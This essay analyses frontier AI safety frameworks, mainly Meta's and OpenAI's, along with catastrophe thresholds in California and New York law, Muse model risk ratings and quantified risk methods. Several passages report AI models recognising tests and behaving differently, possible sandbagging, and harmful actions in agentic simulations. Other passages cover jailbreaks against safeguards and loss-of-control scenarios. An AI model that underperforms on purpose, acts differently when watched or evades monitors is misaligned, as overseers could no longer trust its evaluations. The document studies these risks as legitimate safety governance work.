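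Meta could defend the entry on the grounds that each victim feels the loss at once and that laundered money is usually gone for good, but similar reasoning would justify including many other harms. Someone who loses a job to automation, or is refused a loan because of a biased model, also feels the loss at once. Meta doesn't explain why scams qualify and these harms don't. Because it runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, it may know a lot about scams and have good reasons to worry about them. Those would be sensible grounds for including the entry, but they aren't among the four criteria.

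A nuclear attack would be catastrophic, immediate and impossible to undo, and a small group cannot carry one out today. Meta still leaves nuclear weapons off its main list, arguing that the main obstacle is getting the material, not the expert knowledge that a model could supply. The unmet criterion must therefore be plausibility, because Meta doubts that AI would enable such an attack. That seems reasonable as long as the material stays hard to get. The Berkeley paper on intolerable risks is more cautious about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It accepts that a novice's knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the material, but it sets its thresholds conservatively because nobody can estimate that chance reliably.

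The criteria work least well for gradual loss of human oversight. An organisation might let AI systems take over more of its decisions until its staff no longer understand the work well enough to step in. Meta describes this possibility and warns that the erosion could spread through society as people come to rely on AI. The loss would be slow, but it would be irremediable if nobody had the skills to take back control, so it could meet the last criterion. Meta puts it on a separate list of "emerging" outcomes because the methods for evaluating such risks are too undeveloped. Testing a single model before release can show whether it evades a monitor, but not how ten years of dependence on AI would affect the people overseeing it.

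Meta's emerging list also includes AI systems that control physical machinery, such as swarms of drones. Meta can at least suggest a test for these systems. If a model can't fly a simulated drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture, Meta might conclude that the model couldn't direct an attack.

The most testable outcomes are not always the most urgent. Gradual loss of oversight, for example, could turn out to be worse than the scams on Meta's main list. Meta's defence is that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. That is a reason to put testable outcomes first, but a company that assumes they are also the most urgent will do a lot of work on the risks it already understands best.

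### The same filter at OpenAI

OpenAI's experience suggests that prioritisation is no harder for a capability-led framework than for one that starts from outcomes. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Four of these five criteria are nearly the same as Meta's, which influenced them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the criteria as a way of "prioritizing high-risk capabilities", which is very close to Meta's own argument.

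The additional criterion, "measurable", requires tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. The difference from Meta's criteria is partly one of presentation, since Meta's definition of "plausible" already requires a scenario that testers can simulate. OpenAI separates whether a harm could happen from whether anyone can test for it, which is useful because an outsider can see which of the two kept a risk off the list.

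OpenAI, for example, places nuclear and radiological threats in a second group, "Research Categories", for which it intends to develop better threat models and tests. Like Meta, it points to the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material, and it adds that the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody outside government can fully study the risk. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and checks how well the refusals work.

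The two companies' main lists overlap a good deal, but they differ in ways that their almost identical criteria don't explain. Unlike Meta, OpenAI has no category for scams. It also treats sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests from how it would in real use, as a subject for research, whereas Meta counts the loss of the ability to evaluate models as a catastrophic outcome. These differences may come largely from the judgement of the people applying the criteria.

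OpenAI still has to think about outcomes to use its criteria. For example, its definition of "net new" depends on whether people can already bring about an outcome. In this sense, Meta is right to start from the harms it wants to prevent, but OpenAI does so too. The prioritisation argument therefore supports using outcomes to decide which risks to work on, but gives no further reason to use them to decide when a model has become too dangerous.

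Meta's contrast with "theoretical risks from particular capabilities" also looks unfair to its competitors. OpenAI tracks only three kinds of capability, and it removed persuasion from its framework when it adopted the criteria for inclusion. A capability-led developer can therefore use such criteria to shorten its list too.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

Whether a harm belongs on the list also depends on how bad it must be to count as catastrophic. Meta gives no number, and one of its biological entries covers "medium-impact" weapons without defining them. *California SB 53* (2025) sets the level at harm to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage, and the amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, uses the same figures. New York will not enforce its law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More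 Closely with California*.

| | Deaths and injuries | Financial harm | Must it come from a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated |
| California and New York | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |

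OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times the figure in the two laws. An attack that killed 300 people would be well above the legal threshold but would not count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it set its threshold high so that the worst risks would get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms.

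The numerical gap may matter less in practice than it appears to. A model that could help kill thousands of people with a biological weapon could probably also help kill 51, so a developer looking for the larger harm would often find the smaller one too. The gap matters more for harms that are serious but unlikely to grow very large. A chemical attack on a railway station might kill dozens of people and almost certainly wouldn't kill thousands. OpenAI tracks chemical weapons anyway, but it prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category.

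California's law defines catastrophic risk, so the large developers it covers can't rely on their own definitions alone. They must publish thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. This combines the two approaches, because the legislature defines the outcome and each company sets its capability thresholds. The law also supplies part of what Meta's framework lacks, although version 2 of the framework doesn't adopt the state's figures.

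The law covers a narrower range of events than a reader might expect from its low numbers. The model has to do one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in carrying out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang used a model to help attack a hospital network and directed it at every step, the attack would apparently fall outside this definition. It could fall under Meta's first cyber entry, which doesn't require the model to act alone. But California's law covers nuclear weapons, which Meta does not include.

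The harm must also arise from "a single incident". Suppose a group uses an AI system to carry out 2,000 ransomware attacks, each costing the victim $2 million. The total is $4 billion, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion. Or suppose an automated scam takes $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year. The victims lose $2 billion in total, and the law specifically mentions theft by false pretence, but a court might well count 100,000 incidents rather than one.

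An earlier draft of the Californian bill would have handled both examples better. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the draft counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law therefore has a lower casualty threshold but covers fewer campaigns. The original New York bill also set its threshold at 100 people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

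A single-incident rule has practical advantages. Investigators can date an incident, look for its cause and ask what the model contributed, whereas a year of separate crimes may involve several models and many criminals. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, which would be difficult if nobody could say when an incident had begun. But the law doesn't define "incident", so if one piece of malicious software spread by itself to thousands of companies, a lawyer could argue that this was one incident or thousands.

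More importantly, the rule leaves out harm that doesn't come from a distinct incident. Widespread job losses, discrimination in lending or a slow decline of trust in elections could affect millions of people without any single event killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

### Who chooses the list

Harms of this kind are the main concern of critics who think developers' lists are too narrow. Meta wrote its four criteria, decides which outcomes meet them, and may remove an outcome that it concludes no longer meets them. A company has an interest in keeping its list short, because every entry means more testing and possibly a delayed release. It may also prefer to leave out harms that come from the ordinary use of its products.

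The Berkeley researchers argue that companies should not set the limits of acceptable risk alone, partly because people disagree about how much harm is too much. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one, which is also an objection to a single figure of $1 billion. The researchers cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

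*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* lists a much wider range of risks than Meta or OpenAI does. Its eight categories include weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and deception, and also persuasion and manipulation, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The first draft, in November 2024, defined categories only for malicious use of a model's capabilities. The researchers widened the list because, after workshops and policy developments, they came to believe that the most probable "insidious" risks would come from the combined effect of many AI systems in important areas of life. They worry that developers who concentrate on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities will neglect harms that models already cause.

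Some of the recommended thresholds would be difficult to apply. The threshold for socioeconomic disruption is crossed when AI systems can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without protections such as a basic income, leaving large groups of people with no means to live. A developer can't determine this by testing one model, because the jobs would disappear as thousands of employers adopted many different models, and only a government could introduce the basic income. The threshold for discrimination is more practical, because auditors can compare how often a system approves loans for different groups. The researchers suggest that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, though the result also depends on how the lender uses the model.

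The researchers recognise much of this. For harms that build up across society, they want researchers and civil society to assess the severity, regulators to set the acceptable level, and developers to keep their models within it. They accept that crossing a threshold need not always stop a release, and that misinformation, for example, might call for limits on particular uses instead. They also recommend ranking risks by likelihood and impact, and suggest that it may be right to begin with those against which there are few defences. Distributing a software patch, for example, is easier than protecting a population from a new disease. This approach would be a better guide to priorities than Meta's criteria, which take defences into account only where there is no remedy at all.

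Their paper also argues that the fewer kinds of harm a developer analyses, the stricter its thresholds should be. If society can tolerate a certain total risk from a model, and the developer has measured only three sources of that risk, the developer has to leave room for the sources it hasn't measured. Meta and OpenAI give no sign that they have adjusted their thresholds in this way.

The companies respond that other processes deal with the harms they leave out. Meta writes that these harms "remain serious" and that it handles them through other safety and integrity work. This reply is partly fair. A process designed to prevent a pandemic is poorly suited to biased loan decisions, which need continuous monitoring more than a single decision before release. A framework that covered everything might also draw attention away from the few risks that could kill thousands of people.

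Meta doesn't identify the process that handles each harm its framework excludes, so a reader can't judge whether that process is adequate. An excluded harm may also have no threshold set in advance, no test results in a preparedness report and no rule that would hold back a release. A California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks on catastrophic risk, but not their internal policies on anything else.

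Persuasion is the best-known example. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, but didn't specify which one it failed.

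In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the only technical reason he could find for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harms be instantaneous or irremediable, which he had already criticised when Meta proposed it. He accepted that other teams should handle moderate persuasion risks, but thought OpenAI should not be able to pass a model to another process if it was roughly as skilled at persuasion as someone who could change the direction of a whole country. He also feared that developers would put off work on risks that were not yet dangerous until it was too late.

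OpenAI's Research Categories show how a company could answer part of this objection. OpenAI publishes a possible response for each one, such as heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could help with nuclear weapons. A company could publish a similar entry for every serious harm it leaves off its main list, naming the process that handles the harm and the evidence that would put it back on the list. OpenAI hasn't done this for persuasion, which is neither on its main list nor a Research Category.

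## Measuring how close a model is to an outcome

A developer with an outcomes-led policy has to find out whether a model would help to cause a catastrophe on its list. It can't test this directly by releasing a pathogen or shutting down a hospital, so it relies on much the same evidence as a developer with a capability-led policy. In its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta even describes its high-risk threshold as "defined in terms of model capabilities", since a model reaches it when its capabilities could substantially contribute to a threat scenario.

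The evidence comes from capability tests, expert red teaming and uplift studies. Uplift studies come closest to a real attack because they measure what people can do with the model, but the participants have to work on safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. With all three methods, someone has to judge how much can be inferred about a catastrophe from a test result.

### What a test can rule out

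A capability test is most informative when the model does badly. If a threat scenario depends on a skill, and the model lacks that skill even with good tools and skilled testers, the developer can rule the scenario out. This holds only if the skill really is necessary, the model did not deliberately underperform, and nobody will get much better results from it after release.

It also assumes that the testers made enough attempts. A model with a 14% chance of succeeding at a simulated attack on each attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 20 straight failures don't show that a model's chance of success is close to zero.

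A high score shows much less, because it means only that the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe. It doesn't show that anyone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. For example, WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Muse Spark answered 88.4% of the biology questions correctly, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, while experts got about 60% on a subset. But someone who can answer such questions may still be unable to grow a virus. A high score is therefore a reason to run a harder test or add safeguards.

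Meta is not always careful about this distinction. In different parts of one report, it writes that Muse Spark "likely" reaches the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons, that it cannot rule this out, and that the model "meets" the threshold. Meta has to add safeguards in all three cases, but the statements express very different degrees of confidence.

### How Meta rated Muse Spark

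Meta assessed Muse Spark for use in Meta AI, its assistant, and published the results in April 2026.

| Area | Before safeguards | With safeguards | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High, or at least not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Potentially useful answers on many tasks that hold attackers back, then high refusal rates with safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Solved 19 of 27 single-skill tasks but none of ten multi-stage attacks |
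| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Limited ability to do AI research unaided or to pursue a hidden goal |

The most direct evidence on chemical and biological weapons came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with Faculty, an AI company, and outside specialists. Each task represents a bottleneck, a step where an attacker would be likely to get stuck without help. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least 50% of the points and "likely enabling" at 70% or more. Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached one of these levels on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks, and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an attack.

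These tasks show what a developer gains by starting from outcomes, because Meta chose them for their importance to an attack. But the scores could overstate or understate how much the model would help an attacker. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would make an answer useless, so Meta left such "critical failures" out of the published results. A set of instructions could therefore earn 70% of the points and still not work. The model also had no internet access or other tools, so it might do better in real use. Meta had other consultants review some of the tasks and answers, and their feedback supported the view that the unprotected model could make an attack easier.

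One open-weight model did about as well as Muse Spark, reaching the "enabling" levels on 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 planning tasks. A developer that compared Muse Spark only with models already available might have concluded that it added little risk. Meta still treated Muse Spark as high-risk, which is consistent with measuring added risk against a baseline without general-purpose AI.

The assessment did not fully cover one entry on Meta's list, the development of biological weapons with novel capabilities. Meta thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks there, but put off the full assessment until a future deployment made it necessary. It considered the other two entries more relevant to a chat assistant without an API.

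The published evidence for the lower rating with safeguards comes mainly from refusal tests. Meta AI refused 98% of the 501 prompts in BioTIER, and more than 90% under each of five standard jailbreaks, well above the example pass marks in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. But these jailbreaks were fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker would change tactics after a refusal. In a separate test covering all kinds of prohibited content, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time. That test used Muse Spark without Meta AI's additional protections, so the figures are not directly comparable. Meta also monitors users for signs of persistent misuse, but it keeps some of its safeguards secret, which makes the lower rating harder to check than the original one.

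### The cyber and loss-of-control ratings

Muse Spark did well enough on the simpler cybersecurity challenges for the harder tests to matter. Irregular, a security company, tested it on ten scenarios that required breaking into one machine and then moving on to others. It made 20 attempts at each scenario and completed none of them. It sometimes got into the first machine but consistently failed to move through the network. These failures are fairly strong evidence that it could not carry out a whole attack by itself.

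It is weaker evidence about what a skilled criminal could do with the model. Muse Spark solved 70% of Irregular's tasks that tested a single skill, and Meta acknowledges that a model that performs reliably at one stage could meaningfully help attackers who can manage the other stages. The published tests don't measure how much time or money such attackers would save.

Meta's assessment of scams shows how a threat model can change what a score means. In simulated conversations with a sceptical victim, Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above the best of four open-weight models. Charlemagne Labs, which developed the test, had also analysed the costs of different kinds of scam and found that AI could help scammers more with other steps, such as hacking, than with conversation. Meta therefore concluded that a small improvement in persuasion would not let scammers expand their operations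 enough to cause a catastrophe. The same score would have been more worrying if conversation had been the main cost.

Meta assessed loss of control partly by examining whether a model could speed up AI research so much that safety testing could not keep pace, and it set reference scores for this ability. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of coding tasks that take a professional over an hour, below the reference score of about 50%. It won a medal in 15.8% of a set of machine-learning competitions, below the reference score of 60%. But it typically submitted its competition work after about four of the 24 hours allowed, so better instructions or software might raise that score.

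Meta also tested how the model tends to behave. In simulations of agents with access to tools, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta still rated the risk moderate or lower because the model lacked the capabilities that would make these tendencies dangerous, and because Meta AI did not yet give it that kind of access. This is reasonable for a chat assistant, but the rating depends more on the model's limitations than on its behaviour, so Meta would need a new argument for a more capable model with the same tendencies.

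### Models that recognise tests

A test provides little evidence about normal use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Apollo Research tested Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark stated a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% of samples from internal ones.

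Meta then looked for effects on behaviour and found evidence of them in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three tested for dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision, and most were external evaluations with public materials. This is fairly reassuring about Muse Spark's ratings. But even a small effect matters if it occurs in an important test, and private tests are less useful to outsiders, who can't inspect them.

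Meta also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and did not find enough evidence that Muse Spark did this in tests of dangerous capabilities. It acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. The problem is worst for loss of control, because there Meta is trying to detect a model that could deceive its testers.

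Public tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In two of the hacking challenges, Muse Spark sometimes used solutions it had found online, and Meta marked those attempts as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning entries from some of the machine-learning competitions. A developer should therefore be cautious about public benchmarks whether the scores are high or low.

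### The later Muse models

According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, without safeguards, Meta also could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. It relied on the safeguards it had already tested for Muse Spark to reduce that risk. For Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity either.

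In October 2026, Meta reported that it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for Muse Wonder without safeguards. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower in all three areas, according to Help Net Security. Meta promised a full report "soon" but does not appear to have published one by early December. Until it does, outsiders cannot check which tests led to these ratings.

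Meta has given four models in a row the same rating for chemical and biological weapons risk. The rating requires Meta to apply safeguards, but it doesn't show whether Muse Wonder is more dangerous than Muse Spark, or by how much. A model whose risk Meta could not quite rule out gets the same rating as one that could give an attacker nearly everything they need, as long as neither is rated critical.

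### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift studies can give a better idea of how much a model contributes. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory biology. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about the same size, that is about four people with AI and five without.

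Models of that generation already did well on written tests. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scores 85.9% on WMDP's biology questions, only 2.5 percentage points below Muse Spark. If such scores were a good measure of practical help, the participants with AI should have had a clear advantage. Novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and written answers can't give them the manual skill that comes from practice.

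But the trial does not rule out a substantial effect. Because there were so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of 6, which would almost double the rate. A longer trial, or one with easier tasks, might have produced enough successes to show a difference.

The result may also be out of date. On a test of practical virology problems, Llama 4 Maverick scores 26.1% and Muse Spark scores 49.7%. Help with such problems is closer to what a novice needs when an experiment fails, so newer models might help more. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a good answer and act on it, yet two of Meta's three chemical and biological entries concern highly skilled people.

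The trial is a good reason not to treat a high score on a knowledge test as proof of uplift. However, it does not justify releasing Muse Spark or Muse Wonder without safeguards, because it tested neither model and was too small to rule out a worrying effect.

### Setting a limit on probability

Even a precise estimate of uplift would not tell a developer how much is too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI address this question in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They argue that developers should set quantified risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given size may be. In symbols, such a threshold is

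P(harm ≥ S) ≤ p

where S is the size of the harm and p is the highest acceptable probability. A developer also has to specify a period and which harms count. A period of one year would be convenient for a company, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

If the harm could happen without AI, the paper generally prefers to limit the increase in its probability:

P(harm ≥ S with the model) − P(harm ≥ S without the model) ≤ d

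Suppose that S is 1,000 deaths in a year, and ten groups a year seriously attempt an attack on that scale. Without the model, each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about 0.1%. If the model triples each group's chance, this rises to about 0.3%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points.

A developer with an overall limit of 0.5% could release this model without safeguards, but one that allowed an increase of only 0.1 points could not. If safeguards kept three-quarters of the groups from getting any help, the total would be about 0.15% and the increase about 0.05 points, so the second developer could also release it.

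But if the model makes each group ten times as likely to succeed, rather than three times, the increase would be more than 0.2 points even with the safeguards, over twice the limit. Researchers would need thousands of attempts to distinguish a success rate of 3 in 10,000 from one of 10 in 10,000, and the biology trial had only 153 participants. The developer therefore has to use indirect evidence to estimate how much the model multiplies the chance of success, which is the most important number in the calculation.

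Koessler and colleagues consider this unreliability the main objection to quantified thresholds. Strict limits could also tempt companies to produce low estimates. The paper suggests asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person controls the overall estimate. It also argues that regulators should ideally set the limits, since the public bears much of the risk.

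### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Because the estimates are so uncertain, the paper recommends an indirect approach. A company first defines how much risk it would accept, then uses this limit to help set capability thresholds, and relies mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

The second step requires a risk model, which traces the routes from a capability to a harm. In the example above, an increase of 0.1 points corresponds to roughly doubling each group's chance of success. The company would ask experts which capability would have that effect. If they thought a model would have it once it could reliably help novices fix failed experiments, the company could make that ability its capability threshold and test for it.

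This gives the company a reason for where it sets the threshold. The experts may still be wrong about which skill doubles the risk, so the paper recommends that risk limits inform capability thresholds without dictating them. A company could also compare a risk estimate directly with its risk limit before a release, in case the capability threshold is out of date.

Aviation can rely on risk thresholds more directly. Its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is far too low to check with test flights, since a fleet that flew three million hours a year would take over 300 years to reach a billion. Engineers can instead estimate how often individual parts fail and combine the results. This works because similar aircraft make similar flights many times, and inspecting a part doesn't change how it behaves. An AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.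 It can also be used in a huge number of ways, and attackers look for the ones its developer has missed.

Even established industries disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The paper cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, so the limit allows fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. Experts at the OECD discussion on AI thresholds warned that precise probabilities can hide value judgements like these.

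### Combining evidence in a Bayesian network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends using Bayesian networks to estimate risk from test results. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events and facts, with arrows showing which ones affect others. Each item has a set of probabilities that depend on the items with arrows pointing to it. When there is new evidence, the analyst updates one part of the network and recalculates the rest.

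The paper's case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. In a simple hypothetical network, one variable could be whether a model makes phishing messages much more convincing. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 30% chance that it does, and that an employee falls for 6% of the messages if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the share of messages that fool an employee is then 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 2%, or 3.2%.

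The model then scores high on a writing benchmark. The analysts think a model that makes phishing much more convincing would score this high 90% of the time, and other models 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model makes phishing much more convincing rises only from 30% to 39%, and the expected success rate rises to 3.6%. The benchmark changes the estimate little because many harmless models would also score high.

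A trial with real employees would be more informative. Suppose it would find an effect 70% of the time if the model made phishing much more convincing, and 10% of the time if it didn't. A positive result would raise the expected success rate to about 5.3%, and a negative one lower it to about 2.7%. If the company's limit were 4%, a positive trial would put the model over it, but the benchmark alone would not.

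This method makes it easier to see why a developer reached its conclusion. In Meta's assessment of Muse Spark, people weighed benchmark scores, expert opinions and tests of safeguards, but Meta did not publish how much each piece of evidence counted. With a network, a critic could change one probability and see whether the rating would still hold. Analysts could also find which uncertainty affects the rating most and choose their next test accordingly.

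The accuracy of the results still depends on the probabilities and arrows that the analysts put in. In the example, someone had to decide how often a harmless model would get a high score. The calculation also assumes that any errors in the benchmark and the trial have unrelated causes. If the model recognised both as tests and behaved differently, counting them as separate evidence would make the analysts too confident.

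Phishing is a relatively favourable case because it happens constantly, so analysts can compare their estimates with real attacks. Even so, the paper does not propose a definitive risk threshold for it. Analysts could use the same kind of network for a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, but they would have to estimate many of the most important probabilities by judgement, with no similar events to check them against.

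## Revising the list of outcomes

Better probability estimates do not help with a catastrophe that is missing from a developer's list of outcomes. Every developer will have to revise its list, because models gain abilities that its experts did not foresee and some fears turn out to be exaggerated. But by revising the list, a developer can also change which of its own models count as dangerous, so outsiders need to know when it may make changes and what it has to explain.

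### Meta's rules for changing the list

Meta said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework as it learned more, but it set no date for a review and did not promise to explain its changes. It could remove an outcome or threat scenario that no longer met its criteria for inclusion, and add outcomes if models gained new abilities or new kinds of attacker became a concern.

Version 2 now requires Meta to update the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer confirm the new version, and Meta publishes it with a justification in a change log. However, another passage requires Meta only to review the framework every year and update it "as appropriate", so a review might change nothing.

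On the stricter reading, the next version is due by 7 April 2027. As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have published it. Its July report on Muse Spark 1.1 applies version 2, and its October model card for Muse Wonder covers the same three areas of risk, according to Help Net Security.

Meta's change log is useful but incomplete. It lists the main changes for April 2026 but gives no reasons for them, although Meta had promised a justification. It also omits some important changes, including the rewording of the cyber outcomes and the removal of a rule for re-rating critical models. The history of the first version is slightly unclear too. AGORA's copy is labelled "Version 1.1" and dated 3 February 2025, but Meta's log lists only an "initial version" for that day. This may be just a labelling quirk, but the log doesn't contain enough information to confirm that.

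Meta's rules make adding an outcome sound more like a duty than removing one. Meta promises to include other risks that meet its criteria if its threat modelling identifies them, and it draws on research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. It can add an outcome even if current models can't cause it. Removal is optional, but Meta alone decides whether an outcome still qualifies.

An outcome could stop qualifying because a tool other than general-purpose AI had made it possible. Suppose a specialised biology program enabled experts to design a new kind of pathogen. The outcome would no longer be "net new", so Meta could remove it, even though a general-purpose model might help many more people use the program. Meta could instead rewrite the entry to cover less skilled attackers, but its rules do not require this.

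### Four ways a revision can go wrong

| Problem | What happens | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Late addition | The developer adds an outcome after its models can already contribute to it | It lists automated extortion a year after gangs start using its model for this |
| Early removal | The developer drops an outcome that its models could still contribute to | It drops chemical weapons because nobody has yet used AI in an attack |
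| Lowered bar | The outcome stays on the list, but the developer demands less of a dangerous model | It used to hold such models back, and now releases them with a filter |
| Lost comparability | Old and new ratings no longer mean the same thing | It rates two models "moderate" under different definitions |

Outsiders can notice early removal most easily, because an entry disappears from the list. They can recognise a late addition only if they know what models could do before the entry existed. A lowered bar may be hidden in a definition.

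Even a good revision can make new risk ratings hard to compare with old ones. Meta changed the meaning of "moderate" when it replaced its causal standard, so a "moderate" rating in both 2025 and 2026 does not mean that the risk stayed the same.

Meta also changed which models it assesses. Its 2025 definition of frontier AI covered models that exceed the most advanced ones, although another passage included models that only match them. The 2026 definition also covers any model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a listed area of risk, or that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. This is an improvement because a model can be dangerous without being the most advanced. But if Meta now reports more high ratings, that may be partly because it assesses more models.

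When statisticians change how they measure prices, they often calculate both the old and new figures for a while. A developer that revises its framework could similarly rate its next model under both versions. If Meta had done this for Muse Spark, readers would have known how much of any difference between its rating and those of Meta's earlier models came from the new rules.

### The addition of loss of control

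Loss of control is the only new area on Meta's main list. The two loss-of-control entries cover failures of the measures that control AI, one before a model's release and the other while people are using it.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its framework had no threshold for loss of control. Meta did mention two abilities relevant to that risk: deception, which could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research, which could help people make a model more capable. But it treated them as complications in testing for cyber and weapons risks.

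Meta had no threshold for loss of control in 2025, but this probably did little harm. It rated both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 moderate or lower for this risk, and they are more capable than the earlier Llama models. But without a threshold, Meta was partly lucky that its models were not more dangerous.

It is doubtful whether the new entries are outcomes. A company that can no longer evaluate its newest model has not yet harmed anyone. It can keep the model on its own servers while it develops better tests, so the failure is not clearly irremediable. Taken literally, the entry does not meet Meta's definition of a catastrophic outcome, and it also fails one of Meta's criteria for inclusion.

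Meta assumes that loss of control would eventually lead to a catastrophe, arguing that nobody can realistically expect a system beyond human control always to do what people want. That premise seems right, but most software that misbehaves does not cause a catastrophe. An AI system would also need the ability and the opportunity to do enormous damage. Meta partly allows for this by counting only systems that could have a significant effect on the real world as cases of loss of control.

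There is still a good case for including such failures. A chemical plant sets limits on gas leaks as well as trying to prevent explosions, because engineers can measure a leak without predicting which spark would ignite it. Similarly, Meta can check whether its monitoring works without predicting what an unmonitored system would do.

The entries are best understood as intermediate outcomes rather than capabilities. In one of Meta's scenarios, AI development moves faster than the company can evaluate new models. Whether this happens depends partly on how many testers Meta has, since a team three times as large might keep up with models that a smaller one could not.

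Meta's proposed measure for this scenario tracks how fast AI is progressing but not how fast Meta can evaluate it. Meta would conclude that AI progress was accelerating substantially if models saturated benchmarks in several fields within six months of their publication. This would have to happen with at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. But Meta's evaluators might keep up with faster progress, or they might fall behind at the normal pace because the company had cut their budget. A better measure would also include how long Meta takes to evaluate a model properly.

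Intermediate outcomes may also need more frequent revision than harms do. Meta bases its intermediate outcomes on the means of control it has today, so it may have to rewrite them if it finds a better way to keep models under control. That would not be a reason to rewrite an entry about mass casualties.

### The waiting list

Meta's "emerging" outcomes, which include radiological attacks and failures to contain an AI system, are candidates for its main list. Publishing them lets outsiders see which risks Meta has considered and set aside. But these outcomes have no thresholds yet, so they cannot by themselves lead to a high rating or hold back a release. Meta does not say what evidence would move an outcome to the main list, and it sets no deadline for deciding.

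The entry for physical machinery is the closest to ready. Meta has published a sample outcome and a threat scenario, and has suggested a simulated drone test. It might connect the model to the simulation with publicly available software, assuming that anyone with much better private software could probably build a specialised model or carry out the attack by hand. This assumption could fail if somebody sold or leaked the private software to people who could do neither. Meta is still consulting experts on whether to test for nuclear and radiological risks.

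It is harder to justify leaving containment failure on the waiting list, because containment is part of Meta's definition of loss of control. The main list instead covers evaluation and monitoring, which the definition does not mention. Meta says it has more mature ways to measure these.

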